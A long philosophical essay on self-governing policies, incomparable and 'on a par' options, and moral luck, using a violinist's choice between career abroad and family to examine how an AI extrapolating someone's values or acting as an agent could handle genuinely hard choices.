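A policy is an open-ended plan, such as never practising after ten at night. A *self-governing policy* is a standing commitment about which considerations to count as reasons when deliberating, and often about how much weight to give them. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), Millgram compares it to a hiring committee's decision to weigh a candidate's field heavily, use affirmative action as a tie-breaker, and ignore rank. Mira might have a policy of giving her parents' health great weight, her loneliness a little,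 and her old teacher's opinion none.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman uses such policies to explain what it is to value something. Mira values music if she has a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that moves her to act. This differs from judging that something is valuable. She can judge that surgery is an excellent way to spend a life and still give it no place in her own plans, because there are far more good things than anyone can live by.

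Bratman has to explain why a policy represents where Mira stands when a pang of homesickness may not. He wants to do this without imagining a little person in her head who chooses between them, so he looks at what policies do. John Locke held that memory makes someone the same person over time. Bratman accepts a broader version of this view, in which links between earlier plans and later actions also count. If a policy Mira adopted at twenty still shapes what she treats as a reason at thirty-five, it helps make her the same person at both ages.

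Bratman adds the condition that the agent be satisfied with the policy. He adapts this from Frankfurt, for whom satisfaction is the absence of any inclination to change. For Bratman, Mira is satisfied with a self-governing policy if it doesn't conflict with another of her self-governing policies. Only another such policy can deprive it of its authority, so homesickness alone can't.

Bratman illustrates the idea with someone who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner, because a second spoils the evening's work. Halfway through dinner, this person values a second glass more than keeping to the policy this once. Bratman concludes that the policy has the stronger claim to express where the drinker stands, because it organises many evenings rather than one piece of reasoning.

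### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. In Bratman's version, the young man thinks the values on the two sides are non-comparable, so he can't settle the choice by judging their worth. Koi (2026) points out in *Value-deflationist self-control* that this doesn't make his choice random. He would prefer either course to joining the enemy. His preferences are incomplete because they don't rank staying against leaving.

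The student can simply decide to stay. He could also adopt a policy of giving his mother's needs more weight than the war whenever they conflict, which would help him with later questions, such as whether to carry messages at night.

Such a policy doesn't amount to the conclusion that his mother matters more than France. If he had concluded that, he would have to think that anyone in his position who enlisted was making a mistake. But a friend with the same values and the same information could adopt the opposite policy, and neither would have to think the other wrong. The student has settled what to do and has left open which option is better. (The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further and argues that committing oneself to an option can create a new reason for it.)

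This limits what value extrapolation could do for the student. Better information corrects Fred's mistake about the box, but it might leave the student as conflicted as before until his idealised self adopted a policy. An AI that reported this policy would be reporting a decision rather than a discovery, and the student could fairly ask why he shouldn't make it himself.

### Mira with one policy, with two and with none

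Suppose first that Mira adopts a policy of prioritizing her playing for ten years, except in a family emergency. She chooses P, the life of performing abroad. When her mother rings in the week before a concert, she knows what would count as a reason to answer. Her policy can also cover feelings, for example by ruling out guilt as grounds for cancelling. She may still feel guilty, and she still has both ideals, but she governs herself in the moment and over the years. Frankfurt's stricter readers would want her to disown the pull of home, whereas Bratman only needs her to have a coherent way of taking it into account.

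Now suppose Mira has two policies, one of putting music first whenever it conflicts with family and the other of putting family first. Both have shaped her life for years. Because they conflict, she isn't satisfied with either, and neither has the authority to speak for her on this question. She may still govern herself well in other matters, such as refusing to cheat her students or flatter conductors. But an AI that acted on one of the two policies would give it an authority it doesn't have in her own life.

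Mira is closer to the student's situation if she has a policy of counting both music and family as reasons but no policy about their relative weight. If she then accepts a contract abroad, Bratman would say that she governs herself at that moment, since she acts on something she values and doesn't think anything outweighs it. But if she leaves in September, returns in November and leaves again in January, with no new information, she is doing what Bratman calls *shuffling*. Each choice is hers, but the choices don't add up to a career or to a life at home. She might keep some unity through a higher-level plan, such as being loyal to the people who made her a musician. Bratman allows for this but still thinks avoidable shuffling reduces how far she governs her life over time.

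### Can an arbitrary policy speak for someone?

Policies are useful because judgements of value don't fully settle what to do. But then one might adopt a policy just for convenience, and Millgram doubts that such a policy could really be one's own. He describes universities whose honour codes require staff to presume that students don't cheat. A professor can follow this policy in everything she does and still be certain that a particular student has cheated. She is only pretending to presume otherwise, and Millgram worries that people who adopt policies to settle what their value judgements leave open are pretending too.

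The worry seems weaker for Mira than for the professor. The professor's policy is to ignore something she believes. Mira thinks music and family both matter, and has no belief about how they rank for her policy to contradict. An arbitrary choice between things she already values is very different from an arbitrary decision to care about something she thinks worthless.

Millgram also objects to the inference that a policy speaks for a person because it holds her together. A cover holds a book together but may not reflect its contents, and police hold a state together without speaking for it. He imagines spending years of summer afternoons working out detailed policies for giving away a fortune he'll never have. These policies are only a daydream, even though they are stable and nothing opposes them.

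Bratman could reply to the last example that daydreams don't guide anyone's actual deliberation. The example of the police is harder to dismiss. Suppose Mira has discounted her own tiredness since she was twelve, because her first teacher did. This policy has organised her life and none of her other policies oppose it, so it seems to meet Bratman's conditions even if she has never thought about it. Millgram adds that children pick up policies from parents, friends and television, and that these may not fit together. An extrapolator would therefore need to know how a policy survived as well as how long it has lasted.

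### Must she stick to it?

Bratman first defended stability on practical grounds, arguing that people with limited time and attention do better if they don't keep reopening questions. But this doesn't show that Mira should follow her policy on a particular evening when she *has* reopened the question. In 2005, Bratman argued that the general usefulness of stable plans creates a presumption in their favour even then. A present judgement that something else is strictly better normally defeats the presumption, and ignoring that judgement would be policy worship. He made an exception for temptation. The diner knows he would later regret drinking the second glass but be glad if he had refused it, which undermines his judgement that he should drink it.

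Mira's case looks easier in one respect, because she doesn't judge that going home is strictly better, so nothing defeats the presumption in favour of staying abroad. But Bratman says such a presumption only puts the burden of proof on changing the plan, and isn't a further reason to carry it out.

In his later account, Bratman compares a person's life over time to people acting together. When people share an intention, their individual intentions interlock, they respond to one another, and their detailed plans mesh. Similarly, when Mira prepares in January for an audition in March, she relies on her later self to carry on, and in March she fills in the plan she made. Influence runs only from earlier to later, as it does between the generations who build a cathedral. A student who decides to stay with his mother and then enlists for no new reason isn't, in this sense, acting together with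 himself.

To explain why this matters to people, Bratman proposes that planners who govern their lives over time have this self-government as one of their ends, perhaps without realising it. This end can give them enough reason to resist temptation. It also gives them a reason not to shuffle, although it needn't make the student's first choice better, because two non-comparable options can remain non-comparable after one gains an advantage. Other ends can outweigh it, and Bratman accepts that people sometimes abandon an old project for a new one.

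Bratman needs a further restriction to deal with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. You receive the reward before it is time to drink, and you keep it even if you don't. Drinking would follow your plan, but it seems pointless. Bratman replies that the plan extends to the time when you look back on it. You would then regret having drunk the toxin, but you wouldn't regret having resisted the wine.

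Regret is a less reliable guide for Mira. After ten years abroad, she might grieve for what she missed and still stand by her decision, or she might have come to view those years mainly from her perspective as a daughter and regret the decision itself. After ten years at home, she could likewise stand by her decision or regret it.

In his review, Millgram doubts that people care so much about self-governance. He points out that they read romances and thrillers about being swept away, have children, and rearrange their day by phone every few minutes. He also observes that an officer who is only following orders still seems irrational if he ignores the necessary means to his objective. These examples leave open that some people do want to govern their own lives, and Bratman restricts at least part of his argument to them. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes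 the end of self-governance as entrenched but contingent. So if Mira would rather let her life take its course, Bratman's later argument gives her little reason to keep to her ten years. Hinchman (2017), in *What On Earth Was I Thinking*, argues instead that stable intentions rest on a norm of constituting oneself over time, which even an unwilling addict who makes plans can follow.

### Does self-governance count against ambivalence?

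Bratman also uses self-governance to explain why people should be coherent. To govern yourself, you need a place where you stand. If you intend an end but not the necessary means, you have no clear stand on that end. So your reason to govern yourself is a reason to be coherent.

Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, argues that this gives people too few reasons in some cases and too many in others. He imagines intending to propose changes to a graduate programme, knowing that he must circulate a draft before the meeting, and getting distracted. He is incoherent, but it is quite clear where he stands, because he is furious with himself and everything else he values supports the changes.

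Brunero's other objection concerns people like Mira. In his example, Sally is torn between academic philosophy, which she would find fulfilling, and a job in Silicon Valley that would let her give far more to charity. If lacking a place to stand is a reason to change, Sally has a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Brunero finds this implausible, because she is responding correctly to good reasons on both sides. He also thinks Bratman can't call the reason slight, since the demand for coherence is supposed to be strict. He suggests that Bratman might find a principled condition that exempts ambivalence, but leaves open whether this would work.

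Bratman's treatment of Sartre's student suggests a partial answer. The student can govern himself when he chooses to stay, although he hasn't ranked his values. Similarly, once Sally enrols in graduate school, she has a view about what to do, even if she has no view about which life is better. Self-governance may then give her a reason to make up her mind, at least when the application is due, without giving her a reason to be wholehearted. But this answer requires Bratman to give up the idea that a person's standpoint must be completely clear.

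### Self-control without a ranking

Even after someone has made a decision, ambivalence can make it harder to carry out. Philosophers have usually defined self-control as acting on the option one ranks higher, but Koi defines it as bringing one's behaviour into line with one's intention when another motive competes. One of Koi's examples is Joanna, whose husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays. She thinks the cousin deserves to be yelled at, but also that it would be wrong to hurt him. She can't rank the two options, but she makes an effort to hold herself back and remains unsure whether she was right. It seems strange that, on the usual definition, this isn't self-control.

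Koi argues that self-control is harder in such cases. Someone who thinks her choice was better can remind herself why, and her judgement also gives her some motivation. On a bad night in Vienna, Mira has neither resource and can only remind herself that she decided. Koi adds that conditions such as depression and ADHD often make it harder both to rank options and to stick to a choice, and that people who repeatedly fail to carry out their intentions may stop believing they can.

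Mira booked three flights home in one winter. Koi's argument gives an AI that saw this a reason to be careful about inferring that she really preferred being at home. The flights could be failures to carry out a decision she still stands behind, and we would expect such failures from someone who made that decision without a ranking to support it.

### When the policies themselves are wrong

Millgram's most serious objection concerns people who need to abandon their policies altogether. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany who has policies of taking his old supervisor's advice, not acting on outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of career decisions. His supervisor tells him that things will improve. The rumours are outlandish, and all the reasons to leave are political. He ought to drop these policies and flee, but none of his policies supports doing so. If he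 flees, he is plainly thinking for himself, yet Millgram argues that Bratman's theory can't explain what makes the decision his own.

Bratman allows that people can revise one policy in the light of others, and could eventually replace them all. Millgram answers that nobody can have a policy for circumstances they couldn't have imagined. Bratman also presents his theory as a model of one way to govern oneself, which leaves room for others. His 2017 account helps a little more by allowing that someone who decisively rejects an earlier plan may be governing himself at that moment, even though he breaks the continuity of his life. The professor can act on his concern for his own survival, but this doesn't explain how he came to see that his old way of weighing reasons had failed.

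Millgram thinks that people live in segments. They settle into a role, develop policies that suit it, and sometimes have to leave it for something unfamiliar. They then rely on signals such as boredom, frustration and interest to judge whether things are going badly or well, before they have policies for judging this. The old policies still influence them while the new ones take hold, so they aren't satisfied with either set. Millgram regards this as a normal part of a successful life.

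Mira's two policies might reflect a lasting division, or she might be halfway through changing from one life to another. How long she has held each policy wouldn't show which is true. If she were changing, an AI that gave priority to her longest-standing policy would favor the life she was leaving.

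## Hard choices: parity, incomparability and vagueness

Frankfurt and Bratman both look for Mira's difficulty in her will, but it could also lie in the lives she is choosing between. An idealised Mira might find out that performing abroad (P) is better for her than going home to her family (F), if it is, but if neither life is better, there may be no such answer to find. Much of the debate about cases like hers starts from an argument about small improvements.

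### Three relations and a small improvement

Most theories of choice assume that if two options are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse, or exactly as good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Trichotomy Thesis. She adds that every comparison has to be in some respect. Mozart might be more creative than Michelangelo, or better at chess, but he isn't simply better. The respect can be as loose as a list of everything that matters to the choice. For Mira, it can be how good each life would be for her.

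Suppose Mira has thought hard and ranks neither life above the other. It doesn't follow that they are equally good. To see why, let F+ be the same life at home in a slightly better flat, one with a balcony.

1. P is neither better nor worse than F.
2. F+ is better than F.
3. F+ is not better than P.
4. If P and F were equally good, anything better than F would also be better than P.
5. F+ would then be better than P, which contradicts step 3, so P and F are not equally good.
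6. Therefore P is not better than F, not worse than F, and not equally good.

If two piles of coins are equal, adding a coin to either makes it the bigger one. The lives Mira is choosing between aren't equal in this way, because a balcony would be welcome but wouldn't settle where she should live. A large enough improvement might well be reason for her to go home, which is consistent with the argument.

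Someone might distrust Mira's judgement about the balcony, so Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any particular case. It starts with a life at home rich enough to be better than P, then removes a dollar at a time until that life is worse than P. If a single dollar can never turn a worse life into a better one, some life in between must be neither better nor worse than P. That life can't be equal to P either, because then fifty cents more would make it better than P and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could turn a worse life into a better one.

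There are four main explanations of such cases. One life may be better, or the two may be equal, and Mira doesn't know which. The lives may be *incomparable*, meaning no relation of value holds between them, which is how the legal philosopher Joseph Raz sees many choices. "Better" may be vague, so that it is neither true nor false that P is better, as the philosopher and economist John Broome argues. Or the lives may be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, as Chang proposes.

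People often say instead that the values are *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some authors use this word interchangeably with "incomparable". *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) uses "incommensurable" only for the lack of a common unit, which doesn't by itself make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly does more for your well-being.

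### Ignorance

Value extrapolation could most easily handle Mira's choice if ignorance made it hard, because extrapolation supplies more knowledge. That explanation is also plausible, since Mira can't foresee thirty years of either life.

Chang replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a sharp Sumatra coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Nobody is better placed than you to judge how these drinks taste to you.

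A sceptic can accept this about drinks but deny it about careers. Chang therefore imagines an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates, Aye and Bea, have shown in their writings so far. The members have read everything, argued about it and consulted experts around the world, and they conclude that neither has shown more talent. They base this conclusion on positive evidence, not just on a lack of evidence that one has shown more. Anyone who blames ignorance has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. *Hard Choices* also cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make the judgements the small-improvement argument needs, though this doesn't show that the judgements are correct.

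Ignorance could still explain Mira's case, since she has no special authority about how her life will go. But if it were the whole explanation, then as she learned more, smaller improvements to one life should be enough to settle her choice. If she knew in detail what each life would be like and a balcony still made no difference, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation. Philosophers can't run this test on real people, but they could try it with a good simulation of Mira.

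### Incomparability and the chaining argument

If the small-improvement argument is sound, Raz can conclude that P and F are incomparable. Chang disputes this inference and tries to show that some options are comparable even though none of the three standard relations holds. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
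2. We can imagine a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each differing from the next by a small change in one aspect of creativity.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above him, and eventually with Michelangelo.
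6. Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

One could build a similar chain for Mira. P is clearly better than a wretched life at home, in a damp house with parents who barely speak to her. If that life improved a little at a time until it became F, it is hard to believe that any one step would make her unable to compare it with P.

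Premise 4 has exceptions. Suppose nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, so that one outcome counts as better only if at least one of us gains and neither loses. An outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is then incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. But if your 9 rises to 10, the second outcome becomes (10, 10), which is better than the first, so one small change makes the pair comparable. Chang therefore limits the premise to cases where we can balance one consideration against another. The chaining argument may not apply to Mira if part of being a devoted daughter is refusing to weigh her parents against her career at all.

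The main objection is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if we repeat that step often enough, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Each step seems plausible because the boundary is vague, but that doesn't make the whole chain sound.

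Chang anticipated the worry and points out that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, adding one to a natural number always gives another natural number, however many times you repeat it. She also suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because things are either comparable or not, although she admits that this may not be decisive. Elson thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. Chang answers in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations that make things comparable were vague too.

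Andersson raises a different concern in *Parity and Comparability* (2016). As Chang reports it, he thinks premise 4 assumes what it should prove, because any difference, however large, consists of small differences in single respects. Chang replies that she applies the premise only to some cases, and that readers have to consider those cases for themselves. The argument therefore depends heavily on intuition. It doesn't rule out incomparability, but it makes the view uncomfortable, because defenders have to accept a boundary somewhere between the wretched life at home and F.

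Another of Chang's arguments is about justification. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts. Raz says that you can still rationally choose the pear because you want it. Chang replies that if your wanting it was relevant, you should already have counted it when you compared them, so you are now counting it twice. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in changes the question. This argument depends on her view that any rational choice has to be justified by a comparison, so someone who thinks it is enough that the pear isn't worse won't accept it.

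### Vagueness

On Broome's view, asking whether P is better than F is like asking whether Eddie, who is losing his hair, is bald. Chang concedes that most philosophers writing on the subject prefer some form of indeterminacy, and she offers two tests to show that they are mistaken.

One test is to stipulate an answer. If a form requires us to record Eddie as bald or not bald, we can pick one, and there is nothing more to find out about his hair. If Mira declared that "better" applied to P, she would still wonder which life was better. Chang calls this leftover question the *resolutional remainder*. Her critics have suggested that it is only the anxiety people feel when a lot is at stake. She replies that it also arises for a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, though little depends on the answer.

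In the other test, Mira changes her mind. She turns down F+ and goes abroad. A month later, the flat with the balcony has gone, and she gives up P for F. Both choices were hard, and neither seems irrational, but she has ended up with F when she could have had F+. No way of making "better" precise ranks P above F+, F above P and F+ above F, so someone who explains the case by vagueness has to say that Mira made a mistake somewhere. Broome, as Chang reports, suggests that most of the blame can fall on the first choice. Chang sees no mistake, because she thinks people facing hard choices may change direction and accept the loss.

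This seems right about a single change of mind. If Mira switched every winter and lost a little each time, more people would side with Bratman, who thinks avoidable shuffling detracts from governing one's own life. The stipulation test is more persuasive, though mainly against the view that the vagueness is in our words.

### What parity adds

Chang explains parity by distinguishing the direction of a difference in value from its size. When one dessert is better than another, the difference favours it and is greater than zero. When two are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. Lemon sorbet and apple pie are on a par. They give such different pleasures that the difference in value between them isn't zero, but it favours neither.

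| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it greater than zero? | What a rational person does, on this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Chooses the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Picks either, perhaps by tossing a coin |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commits to one or drifts into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to describe | There is no difference to describe | Selects one without guidance from reason |

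She suggests that two options are on a par if they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in quality. Parity is not transitive, since F is on a par with P, and P with F+, but F+ is better than F.

A difference with a size but no direction is hard to picture. *Modeling parity and incomparability* (Rabinowicz 2007) develops an easier idea from Joshua Gert, that comparing two things means judging which preferences between them are appropriate. Roughly, two lives are equally good if Mira ought to be indifferent between them, and on a par if she may reasonably prefer either. This would explain why she may still prefer P when home comes with a balcony.

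### Creating a reason by committing

Chang distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from outside the will, such as facts about an orchestra or Mira's parents, from *will-based reasons*, which come from a person's own commitment. When the given reasons are on a par, Chang thinks Mira can commit herself to some feature of one life, such as the demands of performing, and so give herself a new reason to choose that life. She may then have most reason to go abroad. Another violinist with the same talent and family circumstances could commit herself to life at home, and each would have become someone for whom her own choice is right.

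This commitment is supposed to change what Mira has most reason to do, whereas a policy of Bratman's kind would settle what she does. Unlike a promise, it doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it the next moment. She could also drift into going abroad because the contract arrived first or her teacher expected it. Although Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters", she considers drifting rational too.

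An obvious objection is that if willing something can make it a reason, people could apparently justify anything by wanting it firmly enough. Mira's commitment also seems arbitrary. She had no better reason to commit herself to P than to F, so it is unclear how the commitment could leave her with more reason than a coin toss would.

Chang answers the first complaint by saying that the power works only within the limits that given reasons set, so nobody can will herself a reason to maim or murder. This is a good answer as long as the options really are on a par. If home was better and Mira failed to see it, committing to the stage would not correct her mistake.

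The complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer. Chang compares willing a reason to stipulating what a word means, but this also presupposes that one can succeed. More fundamentally, she thinks that if outside facts always determined our reasons, we would only discover how to live and never decide it. That explains why someone might want the power to will reasons, but not why using it gives Mira a reason when a coin toss wouldn't. It may be enough to say that she chose P and now cares about it more.

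If the account is correct, the commitment also has to be Mira's own. A simulated Mira might commit herself to the stage and acquire a reason to perform, but it doesn't follow that the real Mira has that reason. (Idealised versions of her might themselves be on a par.)

### Agents that optimise

An AI acting for Mira would first have to notice that her choice is hard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) argues that agents designed as optimisers can't do this, and calls this inability the Identification Problem. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal, so the argument doesn't depend on whether Raz or Chang is right.

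One of the two basic ways to optimise for several objectives is *scalarised optimisation*, which gives each objective a weight and adds the weighted scores into a single number. A driverless car may combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use like this and take the route with the best total. Either two routes have equal totals or one has a better total than the other, so the car can never treat them as incommensurable.

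*Pareto optimisation* keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. These options form the *Pareto frontier*. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, trading off total deaths against fairness between regions. They plotted the frontier and left the choice to policymakers.

A frontier is not a list of options on a par, though it looks like one. Made-up scores for Mira show why. Z is a life abroad in which she never sees her family and plays very slightly more. The last two columns give weighted totals. Model A weights music at 0.45 and home life at 0.55, and Model B reverses the weights.

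| Option | Music | Home life | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 5.70 | 6.30 |
| F | 3 | 9 | 6.30 | 5.70 |
| F+ | 3 | 9.2 | 6.41 | 5.79 |
| Z | 9.2 | 0 | 4.14 | 5.06 |

Two options can both be on the Pareto frontier without being on a par, because the frontier shows where objectives conflict, while parity compares options as wholes. P, F+ and Z are all on the frontier, but Z isn't on a par with P, because it sacrifices Mira's whole family life for a trivial gain in music. In Wang's starker example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal. Options on a frontier can also be exactly equal, as when a shopper is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. And Mira finds F on a par with P, even though F isn't on the frontier once F+ is available.

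A frontier also doesn't determine what an agent should do. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that using a frontier only postpones the weighing of values. When the agent acts, it must use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person.

Language models complicate the argument, since they can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a model discussing Lisbon and Barcelona is playing a decision-maker and has no stake in the holiday. An even spread of probabilities over the answers wouldn't show that the model finds the choice hard either, because uncertainty and equally good options also produce one. But Wang concedes that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, on which many of today's agents are built. An assistant might serve Mira well enough by recognising from her description that her choice is hard and asking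 her about it, even if it finds nothing hard itself.

### What goes wrong, and what might help

Wang identifies three problems for alignment. One, the *blockage problem*, is that many alignment methods need exact weights for our values, and there may be no correct ones, even if every expert agrees about what matters. Another, the *untrustworthiness problem*, is that we would be wary of a person who found the choice Sartre's student faced easy, and may feel the same about a machine. This is the weakest of the three because, as Wang acknowledges, people already rely on simple programs that treat no choice as hard.

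The *unreliability problem* applies most directly to Mira. If she goes abroad, she may have preferred P, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. An AI that learns from her behaviour sees the same choice in all three cases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise object that reward functions assume complete preferences, and they suggest aligning AI with the norms of its social role instead. Wang answers that the norms of a role can also lead to hard choices.

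Wang proposes an ensemble of scoring models with slightly different weights as a possible solution to the Identification Problem. If all the models score one option highest, the agent prefers it, and if their rankings conflict, it treats the choice as hard. Models A and B already work this way. They rank P and F differently, and still rank P and F+ differently, although both rank F+ above F. Both also rank P above Z, which couldn't be determined from the frontier.

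Wang hasn't tested the idea, and somebody would have to decide which weights to allow. We also can't learn from the ensemble why the choice is hard, because its scores would be the same under different interpretations of its models. Wang takes each model to be one permissible way of weighing the objectives, but Broome could take each to be one way of making "better" precise, and an engineer could take each to be a guess at the correct weights.

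Recognising a hard choice still leaves what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, is to come to prefer one option through deliberation that changes one's own priorities. Current systems can't do this as people do, because even those that modify their own reward models follow procedures that people designed for them. Wang considers three ways to proceed:

- The agent can hand the choice to a person, which Chang favours. This would be hopeless for a car that meets many such choices on every journey.
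- It can pick at random, which is fine for choosing a holiday but seems wrong for Sartre's student.
- It can revise its own objectives until it has a preference. This might make it accountable for the result, but also harder to understand and more likely to drift away from what people want.

Handing the choice back to Mira works for deciding where to live, since she rarely makes that decision and has time to think, but it works less well for her smaller decisions. An assistant that manages her diary will repeatedly have to choose between a rehearsal and a family lunch, and it isn't much help if it asks her every time. It could toss a coin over one lunch, but a year of coin tosses would give her a way of life that nobody had chosen. If it changed its own priorities instead, it would favour one of her two lives even though Mira still had no preference between them.

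## Gauguin's choice and the judgement of the later self

If Mira can't rank her two lives now, she might ask which one she would later be glad she chose. People often make big decisions this way, and Yudkowsky uses a similar test in CEV when he counts Fred's predictable regret about box A as a reason to give him box B. But Fred is much the same person after he opens a box, whereas ten years on the stage or at home with her parents would change how Mira judges things. Bernard Williams discussed such choices in "Moral Luck", an essay he wrote for a 1976 symposium and later revised. The Information Philosopher website reproduces the revised version.

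### A painter who leaves his family

Williams imagines an artist who turns away from people with urgent claims on him so that he can live where he can paint. He calls the man Gauguin but says he won't be limited by historical facts. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The View from Here*, R. Jay Wallace's book on regret, Williams's painter, unlike the real Gauguin, leaves his wife and family for Tahiti to develop his talent. Williams also sets aside the case of a painter who doesn't care about his family, and considers one who does care, expects the consequences for them to be grim, and leaves anyway.

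Nobody can foresee whether Gauguin will succeed, yet Williams claims that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin has grounds for thinking he was justified if he becomes a real painter, recognised or not, but not if he turns out to lack the gift, however carefully he thought about the choice beforehand.

It is hard to find a rule that could have justified Gauguin in advance. A rule that great artists may neglect their families wouldn't help, because he doesn't yet know whether he is one. If the rule covers anyone who is *convinced* he is a great artist, it rewards obstinacy and self-delusion. If he must be *reasonably* convinced, it is unclear how he could qualify, and Williams asks whether he should consult professors of art.

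We often judge a decision by how well the person thought it through rather than by how it turned out. Williams thinks this makes most sense for decisions that recur. If you plan a journey badly, you can express your regret by resolving to plan the next one better. Gauguin may learn a good deal in Tahiti, but he won't face the decision to leave his family again, so any regret he feels won't take this form.

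### Luck inside and outside the project

Only some failures would prove Gauguin wrong. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he is left neither justified nor unjustified, and he will never know whether he could have succeeded. Williams calls this kind of luck *extrinsic* to the project. *Intrinsic* luck concerns what the project itself depends on, which for Gauguin is almost entirely whether he has the talent. Years of worthless paintings would therefore leave him unjustified.

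Intrinsic luck can also depend partly on other people. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son to live with Vronsky. If an accident had killed Vronsky, their life together would have ended, but it would not have been a mistake. Instead, they need more from the relationship than they can make it provide, and Anna can no longer bear what she did for it.

For Mira, a broken wrist would be extrinsic bad luck, and finding that she had nothing of her own to bring to the music would be intrinsic. Her other ideal is more like Anna's, because she might come home and discover that her parents didn't want so much devotion.

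Extrapolation could remove some of this luck. An AI with a good enough model of Gauguin might detect his talent before he left, and he would then be in Fred's position, not knowing a fact that someone else knew. But Williams has another argument, which would apply even if everyone knew how each life would go.

### The later self is a product of the choice

John Rawls recommended planning one's life as a whole, with equal concern for every part of it, so that one need never blame oneself later. Williams compares a life, on this model, to a rectangle that one tries to fill in as well as possible. He thinks the model ignores how the life you lead shapes what you later want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

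1. To compare two ways of filling in your life, you need some set of preferences to compare them by.
2. The preferences you would have within each life are relevant to it, but they differ between the lives.
3. The preferences you have now are fixed, but they aren't necessarily relevant to a life in which you would have different ones.
4. A common currency of satisfaction would let you compare the lives neutrally, but there is no reason to believe in one.
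5. So you can't compare the lives from a standpoint that favours neither.

Someone who thinks that some lives are better than others, whatever anyone prefers, will reject step 1. That objection is less useful to an extrapolator, who is trying to find out what Mira would want. A hedonist will reject step 4 and propose pleasure as a common measure of the two lives. But Mira could learn that both lives would be equally pleasant, or that one would be slightly more pleasant, and still be torn about who to become.

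The argument also explains why Williams thinks success matters so much. If Gauguin succeeds, painting gives his life much of its meaning, so he can't welcome that life while fundamentally regretting the decision that led to it. If he lacks the talent, the project has proved worthless, and he will most deeply regret having chosen it. Williams assumes here that Gauguin finds nothing else to live for, which he admits is a simplification. Without that assumption, even failure needn't lead to regret. For example, Mira might fail as a soloist in Vienna, become a contented teacher there, and be glad she had come.

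### Regret without wishing otherwise

A successful Gauguin might still feel terrible about his family. Williams uses *agent-regret* for the regret that people can feel only about their own actions, unlike the regret any onlooker might feel. A lorry driver who runs over a child, through no fault of his own, feels something that even a passenger beside him in the cab does not. People will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have some doubts about a driver who accepted it too readily. He may also want to make amends. If he would feel fine once he knew that an insurance company had compensated the family, Williams thinks he regrets the accident only as an onlooker would.

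The driver deeply wishes he had acted otherwise, but Gauguin doesn't if he succeeds. As Williams points out, you can regret having had to do something without wishing, all things considered, that you had done something else. When two duties conflict, for example, you may feel agent-regret whichever you fulfil.

An AI predicting Mira's regret would have to distinguish sadness from the wish that she had chosen differently. If it foresaw that she would cry in Vienna every year on her mother's birthday, it would have learned something important about her, but not that she would wish she had stayed at home.

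### What success can justify

In *Moral Luck*, his reply to Williams, Nagel agrees that luck affects our moral judgements. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. But anyone can state the verdict in each case in advance, and it doesn't depend on how the man's outlook changes afterwards. If Gauguin's later judgement were a moral one, he should also be able to say before leaving that greatness would justify him and failure would be unforgivable. Nagel concludes that Gauguin's most basic feelings about his decision needn't be moral.

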